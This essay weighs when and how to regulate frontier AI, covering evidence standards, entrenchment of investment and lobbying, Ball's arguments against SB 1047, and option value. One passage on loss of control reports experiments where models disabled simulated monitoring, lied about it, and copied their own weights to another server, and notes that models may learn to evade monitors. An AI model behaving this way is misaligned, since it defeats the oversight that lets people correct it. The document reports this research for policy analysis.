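In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and sixteen others argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the risks behind "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. They also wanted research on *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with a search engine or a textbook. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument that year when he vetoed SB 1047 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

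Simple arithmetic supports the idea that costlier rules need better evidence. Suppose a rule costs *C* a year and cuts the yearly chance *p* of a disaster costing *H* by a fraction *r*. The rule is worth having when *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*. A rule that costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of a $100 billion disaster pays for itself if the chance without the rule is above 0.2% a year. If the rule cost ten times as much, the chance would have to be above 2%. But in 2023 nobody had a good estimate of *p*, or of *r* for any given rule.

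Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that the demand for evidence can prevent people from getting it. They argue that the existing evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure, that have happened before or that companies choose to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. A good record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings.

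Casper and colleagues print older arguments for waiting beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had company ties that it did not disclose. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note gives no details.

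The tobacco comparison shows why an industry might ask for more proof, but it is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence. Nobody in 2023 had comparable evidence of an AI catastrophe. Fossil fuels are a closer comparison, because scientists predicted the warming before they could detect the damage. But they based that prediction on well-understood physics, and there is no such theory of what a larger language model will do. People can also be right to ask for more evidence, as when an alarm is false.

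Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they separate two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and *process* regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures, including outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and expect them to be far less burdensome than substantive rules.

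Some of the fifteen proposals are more demanding. One would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, and the documentation is meant to put pressure on companies. The paper quotes standard legal advice against writing down dangers, because opposing lawyers can use the documents in court. This advice is a strong argument for a legal duty to document risks, since a firm that follows it will leave no record for anyone to learn from. But because the documents can be used in court, the duty can also change what companies build, which is a greater burden than the paperwork alone.

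The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since both would let the heaviest restrictions wait for better evidence. In 2025 Bommasani and nineteen co-authors argued in *Science* that policy should also speed up the production of evidence. Eight of the twenty contributed to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), prepared for Newsom that June. The report took a middle position, counting modelling, simulation and the history of other industries as evidence alongside harm that had already happened. By August 2026 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers from around the world agree on, included a request to policymakers for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure". Whether a government may restrict a model because of tests and reasoning alone is harder to settle,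 and depends a good deal on the risk.

### Software attacks and loss of control

People understand how software attacks work. An attacker looks for a flaw to break in through, and the program's owner tries to fix it first. It was clear in 2023 that a model good at finding bugs would help both of them, as the white paper said, but not when this would happen.

Attacks also come in many sizes, so evidence can build up from small ones before a very large one. By the end of 2025, an AI agent in one competition had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their operations. Much of the information about them came from AI companies' own analyses. It was still unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

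That uncertainty affects the choice of rule more than the timing. A rule that kept capable models from everyone would also keep them from the people who repair software. Anderljung and Korinek suggested that defenders should use such models to fix flaws before hackers could get access to the models. A government can require this before a disaster, because it is already clear how this would help. The government can then count how many flaws defenders fix in time, and change the rule if it doesn't work. The 2023 argument is strong here, although its premise about unexpected abilities adds little.

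Loss of control is a much less familiar risk. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, while others find that implausible. Requiring proof of harm before acting makes no sense for this risk, because the proof would be the catastrophe itself. But if a plausible story were enough to justify acting, a government could defend almost any restriction.

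A loss of control would require systems to have the ability to escape control, a tendency to use it and a setting that gave them the opportunity. In laboratory experiments, models that researchers told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. Researchers told one model that certain files were its own weights, and it copied them to a new server. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of late 2025 still lacked the abilities needed for a real loss of control, partly because those systems failed at long tasks. Systems have since become considerably better at such tasks.

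The evidence for this risk may also become less reliable as the danger grows. A model that is better at hacking will usually do better on a hacking test, which gives a clear warning, but a model that is better at evading oversight may appear safer when tested. The strongest reason to act before there is proof is that waiting might not produce it.

Lawmakers know least about which rules would help prevent a loss of control over AI. An obvious rule would require developers to train models out of deceptive behaviour, but Bengio and colleagues report that penalising such behaviour can lead models to produce outputs that evade monitoring. The rule could therefore hide the problem it was meant to solve. Governments know more about the settings in which people use AI. They can limit which power grids or payment systems a model may operate, and what it may do there without a person's approval. They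 can set these limits without a theory of how a model might escape control.

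## How control of AI gets harder as it spreads

A government loses little by waiting for evidence if it can control AI just as well later. Collingridge thought that technologies usually become harder to control as they become entrenched. People who apply his power problem to AI often treat three situations as one, though they need different remedies. A developer may have published a model's weights, so that nobody can recall the copies. An industry may have enough money and political allies to block a rule that officials could easily carry out. Or a society may rely on a product so heavily, as it does on the electricity grid, that no government would dare remove it, even if nobody lobbied.

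### Money already spent

A company that has not yet built a data centre can respond to a strict new rule by building a smaller one, but once it has built, it can only fight the rule or take the loss. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. A rule that cut the value of one campus by a tenth would therefore cost its owners about $4 billion. Lobbying costs far less. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia together spent $37 million on federal lobbying between the start of 2024 and September 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, which is roughly a hundredth of that loss.

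Capital investment by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet totaled about $97 billion in 2020. The total for 2025 was over four times as large, and Van Nieuwerburgh reports projections of more than $800 billion for 2026. For the first time, this spending exceeds the cash their operations bring in, so the companies increasingly use leases, joint ventures and private lenders. If a rule reduces demand for computing, banks and investment funds now lose money too, which gives the companies allies in opposing it.

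Savers are also exposed to the AI boom. Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) puts American investment in data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out. An official considering a rule that might frighten investors therefore has to think about voters' pensions. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* reports that economists warn the backlash against data centres could cut off a critical source of investment.

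In Furman's own simulation, the economy depends much less on the build-out than these totals suggest. He assumes that three-quarters of the extra investment is spent on imports, so by the third quarter of 2026 the build-out had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the stock market boom included. If both ended, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which is far from a recession. He stresses that these results come from a single model. Van Nieuwerburgh found that the new kinds of financing obscure some of what companies owe, which is a reason to suspect that a real collapse would be messier.

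Investors also resist some rules much more than others. A data centre can earn as much from a model that has passed a safety test as from an untested one, so a testing rule threatens little of the investment. A cap on training computation, or a long pause, would leave expensive chips idle.

### Users, firms and the Pentagon

People become dependent on a product when they arrange their work around it and stop maintaining the alternatives, as many small businesses did with social media. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). But a person who would be annoyed to lose a chatbot does not depend on it the way a hospital depends on electricity.

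Many businesses used AI at the start of 2026, but they used it lightly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Their firms used AI in 69% of cases, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The US Census Bureau asks a narrower question, whether a firm has used AI in the past two weeks, and gets lower but rising figures. The share was 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees in October 2026, according to a chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

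The best evidence on how hard it is to stop using a model comes from the American military. Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on its classified networks. In February 2026, the Trump administration designated the company a supply-chain risk because it would not loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). The Pentagon planned to remove all of Anthropic's products by the end of August. According to a South Korean news site, it kept using them until around the start of October because Claude, Anthropic's model, was part of several other systems (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

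In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90% of its classified AI work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies' models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him calling it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model". Toh and Mullins, however, thought in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

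Eight months is slow for a software change but fast compared with Collingridge's examples, such as nuclear power. The Pentagon showed that a large public body can leave an AI supplier, but it replaced one company's models with those of OpenAI, Google and xAI, so it did not test whether it could work without AI. The administration also used its power over Anthropic to get fewer restrictions on AI, so the case is better evidence of how much control a government has than of whether it will use that control to reduce harm.

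### Lobbying and election money

Companies can delay or weaken a rule by persuading the people who write it, or by helping to choose them. POGO, an American watchdog group, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in that quarter, the most of any large technology company.

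AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The biggest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules overriding state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anthropic has given money to a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

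The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

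Leading the Future did not do well in November. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was.

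These defeats weaken the claim that the industry can buy the rules it wants, but they do not refute it. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that cryptocurrency groups give money to candidates who are sure to win, partly to reward their loyalty. AI money in safe seats may work the same way. Lobbyists also return to work after an election, and a company that dislikes a bill only has to stop it. Leading the Future has a harder task, because Congress would have to pass a law to override the states.

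Early regulation may have helped to organise the opposition. The Tech Policy Press essay on the first years of AI policy argues that critics of California's SB 1047 kept opposing it even after its sponsors made substantial concessions, and that they will fight the next bill more effectively because they now know each other. The industry's heavy political spending began in late 2024, just after the bill was vetoed, which is consistent with this account. But Donald Trump won the presidency at about the same time, and the Campaign Legal Center describes the first wave of money as aimed at his administration. The sums at stake were also growing quickly, so companies would probably have spent more on politics anyway.

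### Rivalry between states

A government may accept that a rule would make AI safer and still reject it for fear that a rival won't adopt it. If two rival governments reason this way, neither regulates, even if each would prefer that both did. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed close to the best American ones, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. At a summit in Paris two weeks later, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. About sixty countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not.

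The argument that rivalry with China is a reason not to regulate AI depends on China leaving its own AI unregulated. China has had binding rules on public generative AI services since August 2023, including security assessments for many of them, though the rules are partly about political censorship. Rivalry can also lead to more control. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a year before President Biden's executive order on AI, to hold back a competitor. Rivalry makes a government reluctant to slow its own companies, but not reluctant to make them protect model weights from foreign spies.

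### Published weights

Anyone with a copy of published weights can train the model to ignore its safeguards, and a later ban on distribution won't remove every existing copy. In March 2025 Meta announced that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads. One company may download the same model many times, but recalling even a million copies would not be feasible.

An old copy of a model becomes less important as better models appear, and large models need expensive hardware. The full version of DeepSeek's January 2025 model has 671 billion parameters and needs a server with several high-end chips. Newer models reduce many of the risks from old copies, since defenders can use them against a criminal with an outdated hacking model. They help much less against biological weapons. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, its instructions will work just as well in ten years,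 when the hardware to run it will probably be cheaper.

A rule can prevent this loss of control only if it applies before a model is published. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that the conditions for releasing each model, from no restrictions to no release at all, should be based on a risk assessment. One country's rule would not be enough, because a single release anywhere makes the model available everywhere. But even after one model is published, a government can still refuse to allow the next one.

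### Why control may become easier

AI companies replace their leading models within months, and most customers move to the new ones, so a safety requirement for new models could reach most of the people who use AI within about a year. By contrast, a rule that covers only new cars takes a long time to clean the air, because cars stay on the road for many years.

Hosted models don't need replacing, because a company can add a safeguard overnight or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 on the government's orders. Courts may also support the government. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

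The hardware is harder to hide than most of what governments regulate. A typical training campus, as Van Nieuwerburgh describes it, draws 200 megawatts and costs $8.2 billion, and its owner needs land, a power supply and usually permission from local officials. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A government with influence over these companies can restrict who gets the chips and require large data centres to report who uses them. The boom has made these control points more valuable, because a developer now needs more chips to compete at the frontier.

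Controls on chips give control over the largest training projects, not over particular abilities. Anderljung and colleagues point out that developers can also improve a model with better data and new methods. A dangerous ability that needs a giant data centre one year may need a much smaller one a few years later. Inspectors also cannot tell from the number of chips whether a customer is training a model or running an existing one.

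Public opinion has also become a force for control. Americans rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats win Congress. In a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center, 70% of Americans opposed having a data centre built in their area, most of them for environmental reasons or out of concern for their quality of life. A politician could satisfy these opponents by moving a data centre to another county, but this would not make the models trained there any safer.

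Governments have also gained expertise in AI. The Tech Policy Press essay counts the AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test models, as the main success of the early period because they built up this expertise without provoking much opposition. A state with such an institute can write and enforce better rules than it could in 2022. There is therefore a strong case that governments' ability to control AI is growing, but a weaker one that they will choose to use it, because investment, lobbying and foreign rivalry mostly affect that choice.

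### What was entrenched in 2023, and what came later

By the end of 2023, nobody could take back the models that developers had already published, though none was known to be capable of a catastrophe. Rivalry with China was already shaping American policy, and the older technology companies were well established in Washington. According to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Google spent about $6.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years, while OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled it.

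American businesses mostly came to depend on AI, and to sink capital into it, after 2023. In September 2023 only 3.7% of them told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the share was about 10% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings averaged 1.3% of American GDP from 2009 to 2024. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, finds that it accelerated sharply after the end of 2024 and reached 2.5% in the third quarter of 2026. This timing supports Collingridge, because a strict rule in 2023 would have threatened much less capital and met a much smaller political operation than one in 2026.

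Early rules could have prevented only some of this. A duty to test models before publishing their weights could have stopped an irreversible release, at least in the countries that adopted it. The industry would still have gained political power, but investors would have planned for the duty, and companies would have had less reason to fight a cost they were already paying. No early rule could have prevented dependence without keeping a useful product from people who wanted it. A public body can still limit its dependence by using several suppliers, as the Pentagon decided to do after its dispute with Anthropic.

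At the end of 2026, no single hosted model is entrenched, and probably no single supplier is either. Most businesses could still do without AI, although that may change quickly as models take over longer tasks. Large training projects still depend on chips and buildings that governments can find. Developers still control models whose weights are private, unless someone steals the weights.

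## The argument that the rules were premature

Dean Ball, an American technology-policy analyst, thought governments could wait for clearer evidence of danger and still act in time. *The Timing of AI Regulation*, which he published in 2024, made this case against California's SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by future frontier models. Ball wrote that he would not be shocked if evidence of danger came soon. Once it came, he argued, legislators could aim at the most likely risks instead of "stabbing in the dark". He also thought Congress would probably act then, and that it was better suited to the task than California.

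Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center when he wrote the 2024 essay. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that interviewed him, he later spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the American AI Action Plan. He has since announced, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he would build a frontier-policy team at OpenAI.

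### Three beliefs

Supporters of the bill said that events would get out of control if legislators waited for proof. Ball replied that anyone who thinks this must believe three things at once.

1. Models will leap from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, meaning something like $500 million in damage.
2. Nobody will control those models properly. A developer publishes the weights from the start, a company keeps its model private but guards it badly, an open developer catches up and publishes, or a malicious group trains a dangerous model itself.
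3. Policymakers will stay indifferent while this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

He thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that all three would turn out to be true.

### A leap in what models can do

Ball found the leap to cyberattacks the most believable of the three. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target's value than on the attacker's skill, so a model even moderately useful to hackers could do a lot of harm. He was more doubtful about biological weapons, because making one takes equipment and many practical steps, but he still expected a capable model to help a motivated group.

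Models did improve very fast, but there were warning signs. In October 2024 Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* reported that scores on a test of real programming problems had risen from 2% to 49% in a year, and that models could already help with many hacking tasks. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which apparently found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every leading operating system and browser, according to the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. *After Mythos*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the model a step-change in ability.

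Ball could reply that legislators had eighteen months of visible progress in which to prepare. But they could not tell from a score on a programming test when a model would be able to break into a bank, and few treated the scores as evidence of danger until a model had found the flaws.

### Four ways to lose control

Ball doubted that anyone would publish a dangerous frontier model from the start, since training one cost billions and its owner would have to be a fanatic to give it away. He has been right so far. Anthropic, for example, at first let only a small number of companies use Mythos.

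Ball also doubted that open developers would catch up and publish their models, but he was thinking of Meta and the French company Mistral, whose investors and employees he expected to object. A few months later, China's DeepSeek nearly caught up and published its model. Nobody showed that this model could cause a catastrophe, and Ball had argued that a catastrophic model would threaten the Chinese government as much as anyone. But that threat could prevent a release only if somebody in China found the dangerous ability first.

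Ball pointed out that an American law could do little if a hostile state trained such a model itself. That is true, but it does not make the danger smaller.

Bad security at a company with a private model is the hardest case to judge. Ball expected companies to notice misuse because users must first get around the safeguards, which leaves a suspicious pattern of activity. He admitted that nobody had good statistics on how quickly companies notice. Anthropic says it quickly disrupted an espionage campaign that relied on AI. This supports Ball, although the attackers had still been able to start the campaign. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar incidents may go unreported, citing one that involved OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If companies do not report incidents, outsiders cannot tell whether their monitoring works.

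Ball's discussion of private models covers misuse by customers but not theft of the weights or problems inside the company before release. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim quotes the commentator Dave Kasten, who says Anthropic was using Mythos internally for about a month before the American government knew about it.

### Would governments stay indifferent?

Ball's main evidence that the federal government would not be indifferent was the pandemic, when it took control of much of daily life within weeks. He wrote that when the government feels threatened, "it tends to lash out aggressively". The government could even seize the AI laboratories under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry.

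Events in 2026 supported his argument. Senior financial officials met the heads of large American banks within days of Mythos's launch. The Trump administration had revoked President Biden's testing order on its first day in office, but Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that it was now considering reviewing models before release. In June the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its commercial version, Fable.

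The quality of the response was less impressive. In *Leviathan Waking*, published that month in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball compared it to a country that goes within weeks from having no drug regulator to banning a useful drug indefinitely. In his account, officials learned that someone had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and had to judge how serious this was with little time, little technical background and a prejudice against the company. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* makes a similar complaint about an informal White House intervention over Mythos, for which officials had no specific legal authority and no stated threshold.

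Ball had expected evidence to lead to a better law, probably a federal one, but it first led to improvised executive action. He now wants Congress to pass a law that constrains both the industry and the government, but Hashim doubted that Washington could pass even the best bill so far.

### Whether all three beliefs are necessary

Ball asks whether the whole sequence is likely, but a legislator only needs to know whether it is likely enough to justify a rule, which is a lower standard. If there is a 50% chance of a sudden leap, a 20% chance that somebody then loses control of a dangerous model, and a 30% chance that the government responds too slowly or clumsily, the chance of all three is 3%.

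An early rule that halved that chance would remove 1.5 percentage points of risk. That reduction is worth $7.5 million if the disaster would cause a $500 million loss, and a serious testing regime could easily cost more. It is worth $1.5 billion if the loss would be $100 billion. With these invented numbers, Ball's conclusion holds for the smallest disasters he mentions but not for the largest ones that supporters of the bill feared.

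The three chances also depend on one another. A bigger leap leaves officials less time, which makes a slow response more likely. The argument for early rules also doesn't require the government to be indifferent, because a government that cares a great deal can still act late or restrict the wrong model.

Ball reasonably replies that the case for early rules also depends on several assumptions: that the rule covers the right models, that developers obey it, and that it works better than whatever the government would do later. If the chance that all of these hold is one in five, the $1.5 billion falls to $300 million. Ball also thought that hunches, including his own, were not enough to justify expensive policies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, included in their essay list *At a glance*, that estimates of existential risk from AI are too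 unreliable to inform policy. Their objection applies to reassuring estimates too.

### What an early rule can cost

A rule written early may fit a technical method that developers soon abandon. Leicht says this happened twice to the EU's AI Act. The rise of general-purpose models led its drafters to add duties based on training computation and on checks before release. Developers then began improving models by letting them compute for longer when answering, and releasing them in smaller steps, so the EU had to adjust the rules again through a code of practice.

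Leicht doubts that regulators can wait for a clear sign of which method will last. Spending on chips does not reveal it, because the same chips suit most methods. Effects on jobs and growth may appear too late if a new method suddenly makes models much better. He also sees problems with a rule that takes effect only when models pass a certain test, since developers could make a model fail on purpose. He still supports reporting duties and outside testing, because they are useful whatever the method, and he opposed a proposed ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

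Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has seen the same problem in his company's voluntary safety policy. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a fixed list of requirements for future models can leave out some of the biggest risks while requirements that matter very little take up 95% of the compliance effort. A law is much harder to rewrite than a company's policy.

Early rules can also hinder learning. A chartered engineer who blogs as prof serious (2026) argues in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* that uncertainty can justify restrictions that then prevent the experiments needed to reduce it. He proposes an observatory that would collect data and reports of near misses, with a direct route to bodies that can act quickly. This alternative to early restrictions would probably still need an early law, though a light one, to give the observatory access to companies' data.

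Regulating early also has political drawbacks. Leicht argued in his Tech Policy Press essay that dramatic warnings about AI-made pathogens hurt safety advocates' credibility when later studies found limited risk from the models of the time. Early rules also create paperwork immediately, while the disaster they may prevent is invisible. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks suggested that the company had a "boy who cried wolf" problem, a phrase Leicht had used in 2024. But the administration acted against Mythos about two months later, so the lost credibility did not matter for long. Leicht says his argument is less persuasive if dangerous abilities arrive in sudden jumps.

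Ball's worry about precedent is harder to test. He expected many promising technologies in the coming decade and did not want legislators to get used to regulating them for almost entirely speculative risks. The 1992 Rio Declaration had already endorsed action before full scientific certainty, so SB 1047 would not have been the first example of this approach, though it might still have made the next such law easier to pass.

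### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies must first turn new methods into products, which people must then adopt. As an alternative to restricting AI or waiting, they want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover. A hospital with offline backups, for example, can recover from an attack whether a person or a model wrote the malware.

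"AI as Normal Technology" warns that drastic measures designed for a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology with familiar harms such as inequality. A reviewer for Jotwell, a legal journal, notes that the paper objects to aggressive safety laws such as SB 1047 but not to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

Slow adoption gives little protection against misuse. A bank may need years to rebuild its systems around AI, but a criminal needs only access to one capable model to attack it. In May 2026, after Mythos, Narayanan and Kapoor returned to this problem in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They were answering a critic who agreed with them about the economy but thought cyber and biological risks justified restrictions on what companies can release. They still preferred resilience,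 and discussed why governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

That reluctance is a serious problem for their position, because backups and software repairs have to be in place before an attack, so a government must pay for them while the danger is still unproven. A government that refuses both to restrict models and to pay for defences is simply waiting. *Radical Optionality* argues that profound uncertainty is a reason to prepare for a broad range of scenarios, including by building institutions that can govern AI.

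### Cochrane's case for waiting

In July 2026 economists and technology executives published a letter on AI that warned of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" in a much shorter time (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The signatories wanted to "act now" to understand the effects and steer the technology. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, responded in the Cato Institute podcast *AI Must We Act Now* that it makes no sense to steer something nobody yet understands.

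Cochrane wants anyone who proposes a rule to identify a market failure, show that the rule would fix it and consider how the regulator might fail. He expects new jobs to replace the ones AI destroys, as happened after the tractor, and thinks governments can respond to any problems as they occur. He fears that officials with the power to approve chatbots in advance would use it to censor them. He also suspects AI companies of wanting rules that keep out competitors, because they have spent enormous sums on models that rivals can soon match.

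Cochrane's argument is strongest on jobs, the letter's main concern, because a government can wait to see which workers are displaced and then help them. It is weaker on catastrophes. Cochrane worries more about unknown dangers and cyberattacks than about job losses, but answers that nobody required regulators to tell Orville Wright how to set his flaps. Early plane crashes mostly killed people who had chosen to fly, whereas a pathogen or a large cyberattack would harm people who had no dealings with the developer, which is a market failure. Amodei draws the opposite lesson from aviation and wants frontier models to pass safety tests before release, as aircraft do.

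The charge that regulation protects leading AI companies from competition has some force, but the industry is divided. OpenAI's president has helped to fund a political network that wants light regulation, so some leading companies evidently do not see new rules as protection from competitors. A compute threshold can also exempt small developers from the rules, at least until they grow.

### Anthropic's eighteen months

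Waiting can also lead to bad rules if a government writes them in a crisis. On 31 October 2024, Anthropic wrote that governments should act within eighteen months because "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". It feared that delay would lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that slowed progress and failed to prevent the risks. It wanted companies to publish their safety policies and test results, with some way to verify them, and left most other details open.

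The eighteen months ended in late April 2026. By then, according to Amodei, California, New York and Illinois had passed transparency laws, but there was no federal equivalent. Mythos had appeared a few weeks earlier. CMS quotes Anthropic's report on the model, in which the company calls it "alarming" that the world seemed to be heading for superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms. The government took its emergency action in June.

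Anthropic's forecast was accurate about the date and the kind of response, but an earlier law might not have prevented the scramble. SB 1047 was a state bill and could not have bound the federal government. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and Ball thinks the administration treated the company as a political enemy.

A federal law might have helped if it had included safeguards like those in drug regulation. Ball points out that the Food and Drug Administration must explain a refusal in writing, on grounds set by Congress, and that the company can appeal. Legislators could have required notice, reasons and appeals in 2024 without knowing whether the first serious danger would be hacking or biology. The information problem is much smaller for rules about how officials decide than for rules about what a safe model is.

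Amodei, who cites the Collingridge dilemma, now concedes that detailed legislation in 2023 or 2024 would have run a high risk of missing the most important dangers. He thinks transparency was the right policy then, but that the risks are now clear enough to justify binding tests. He also worries that governments' recent actions are at least a year behind the technology. His company, Anthropic, has an interest in the matter because the rules would apply to it and its rivals.

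### Too early, too strict or mis-aimed

People who call a rule premature may be making any of three complaints, and each would need a different remedy.

| Complaint | What would have been better | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | The same rule at a later date | Waiting would have cost little and taught legislators something they needed to know |
| Too strict | A milder rule on the same date | A milder rule would have prevented nearly as much harm at a much lower cost |
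| Mis-aimed | A rule with a different target | The harm came from models, companies or uses that the rule did not cover |

Leicht's history of the AI Act is better evidence that the EU chose the wrong target than that it acted too early. If the drafters had waited until 2023, they would have known about ChatGPT, but they would still have chosen thresholds based on training just before developers found another way to improve models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also criticise the target. They want to regulate large developers instead of models, so a later date would not satisfy them.

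Cochrane presents his objections as reasons to wait, but they apply to strict rules at any date. Censorship and protection for large companies would be just as worrying in a licensing system introduced in 2036. Supporters of early legislation can cite the events of June 2026 as a harmful result of waiting. But Ball objected most to the government acting severely and without clear rules, which it could also have done in 2023.

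The lack of a catastrophe in 2024 and 2025 is also weak evidence that SB 1047 was premature. Ball himself noted that the bill would not have applied to any model publicly available when he wrote, so it would have restricted little in those years.

Ball has complained about both timing and strictness. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, he told Lawfare's podcast that the bill's requirement of transparency about safety plans was a good idea. In 2025 he supported SB 53, a lighter Californian law built around transparency, partly because new models that reasoned before answering had impressed him. That improvement in the models is a reason to think SB 1047 came too soon. But Ball already liked its transparency requirement in 2024, so his support for that part of the bill didn't depend on the newer models.

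## The value of waiting when harm or rules cannot be undone

Supporters of early AI rules worry that a dangerous model could spread beyond recall, and critics worry that a bad law could stay in force for decades. Economists have studied irreversible choices since the 1970s, when they showed that keeping a choice open has value while people are still learning, which they call option value. It favours early caution if the harm is hard to undo, and waiting if the rule is hard to undo.

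### Forests and ring roads

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop natural land if doing so would permanently destroy it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain value with its average will make too many irreversible decisions.

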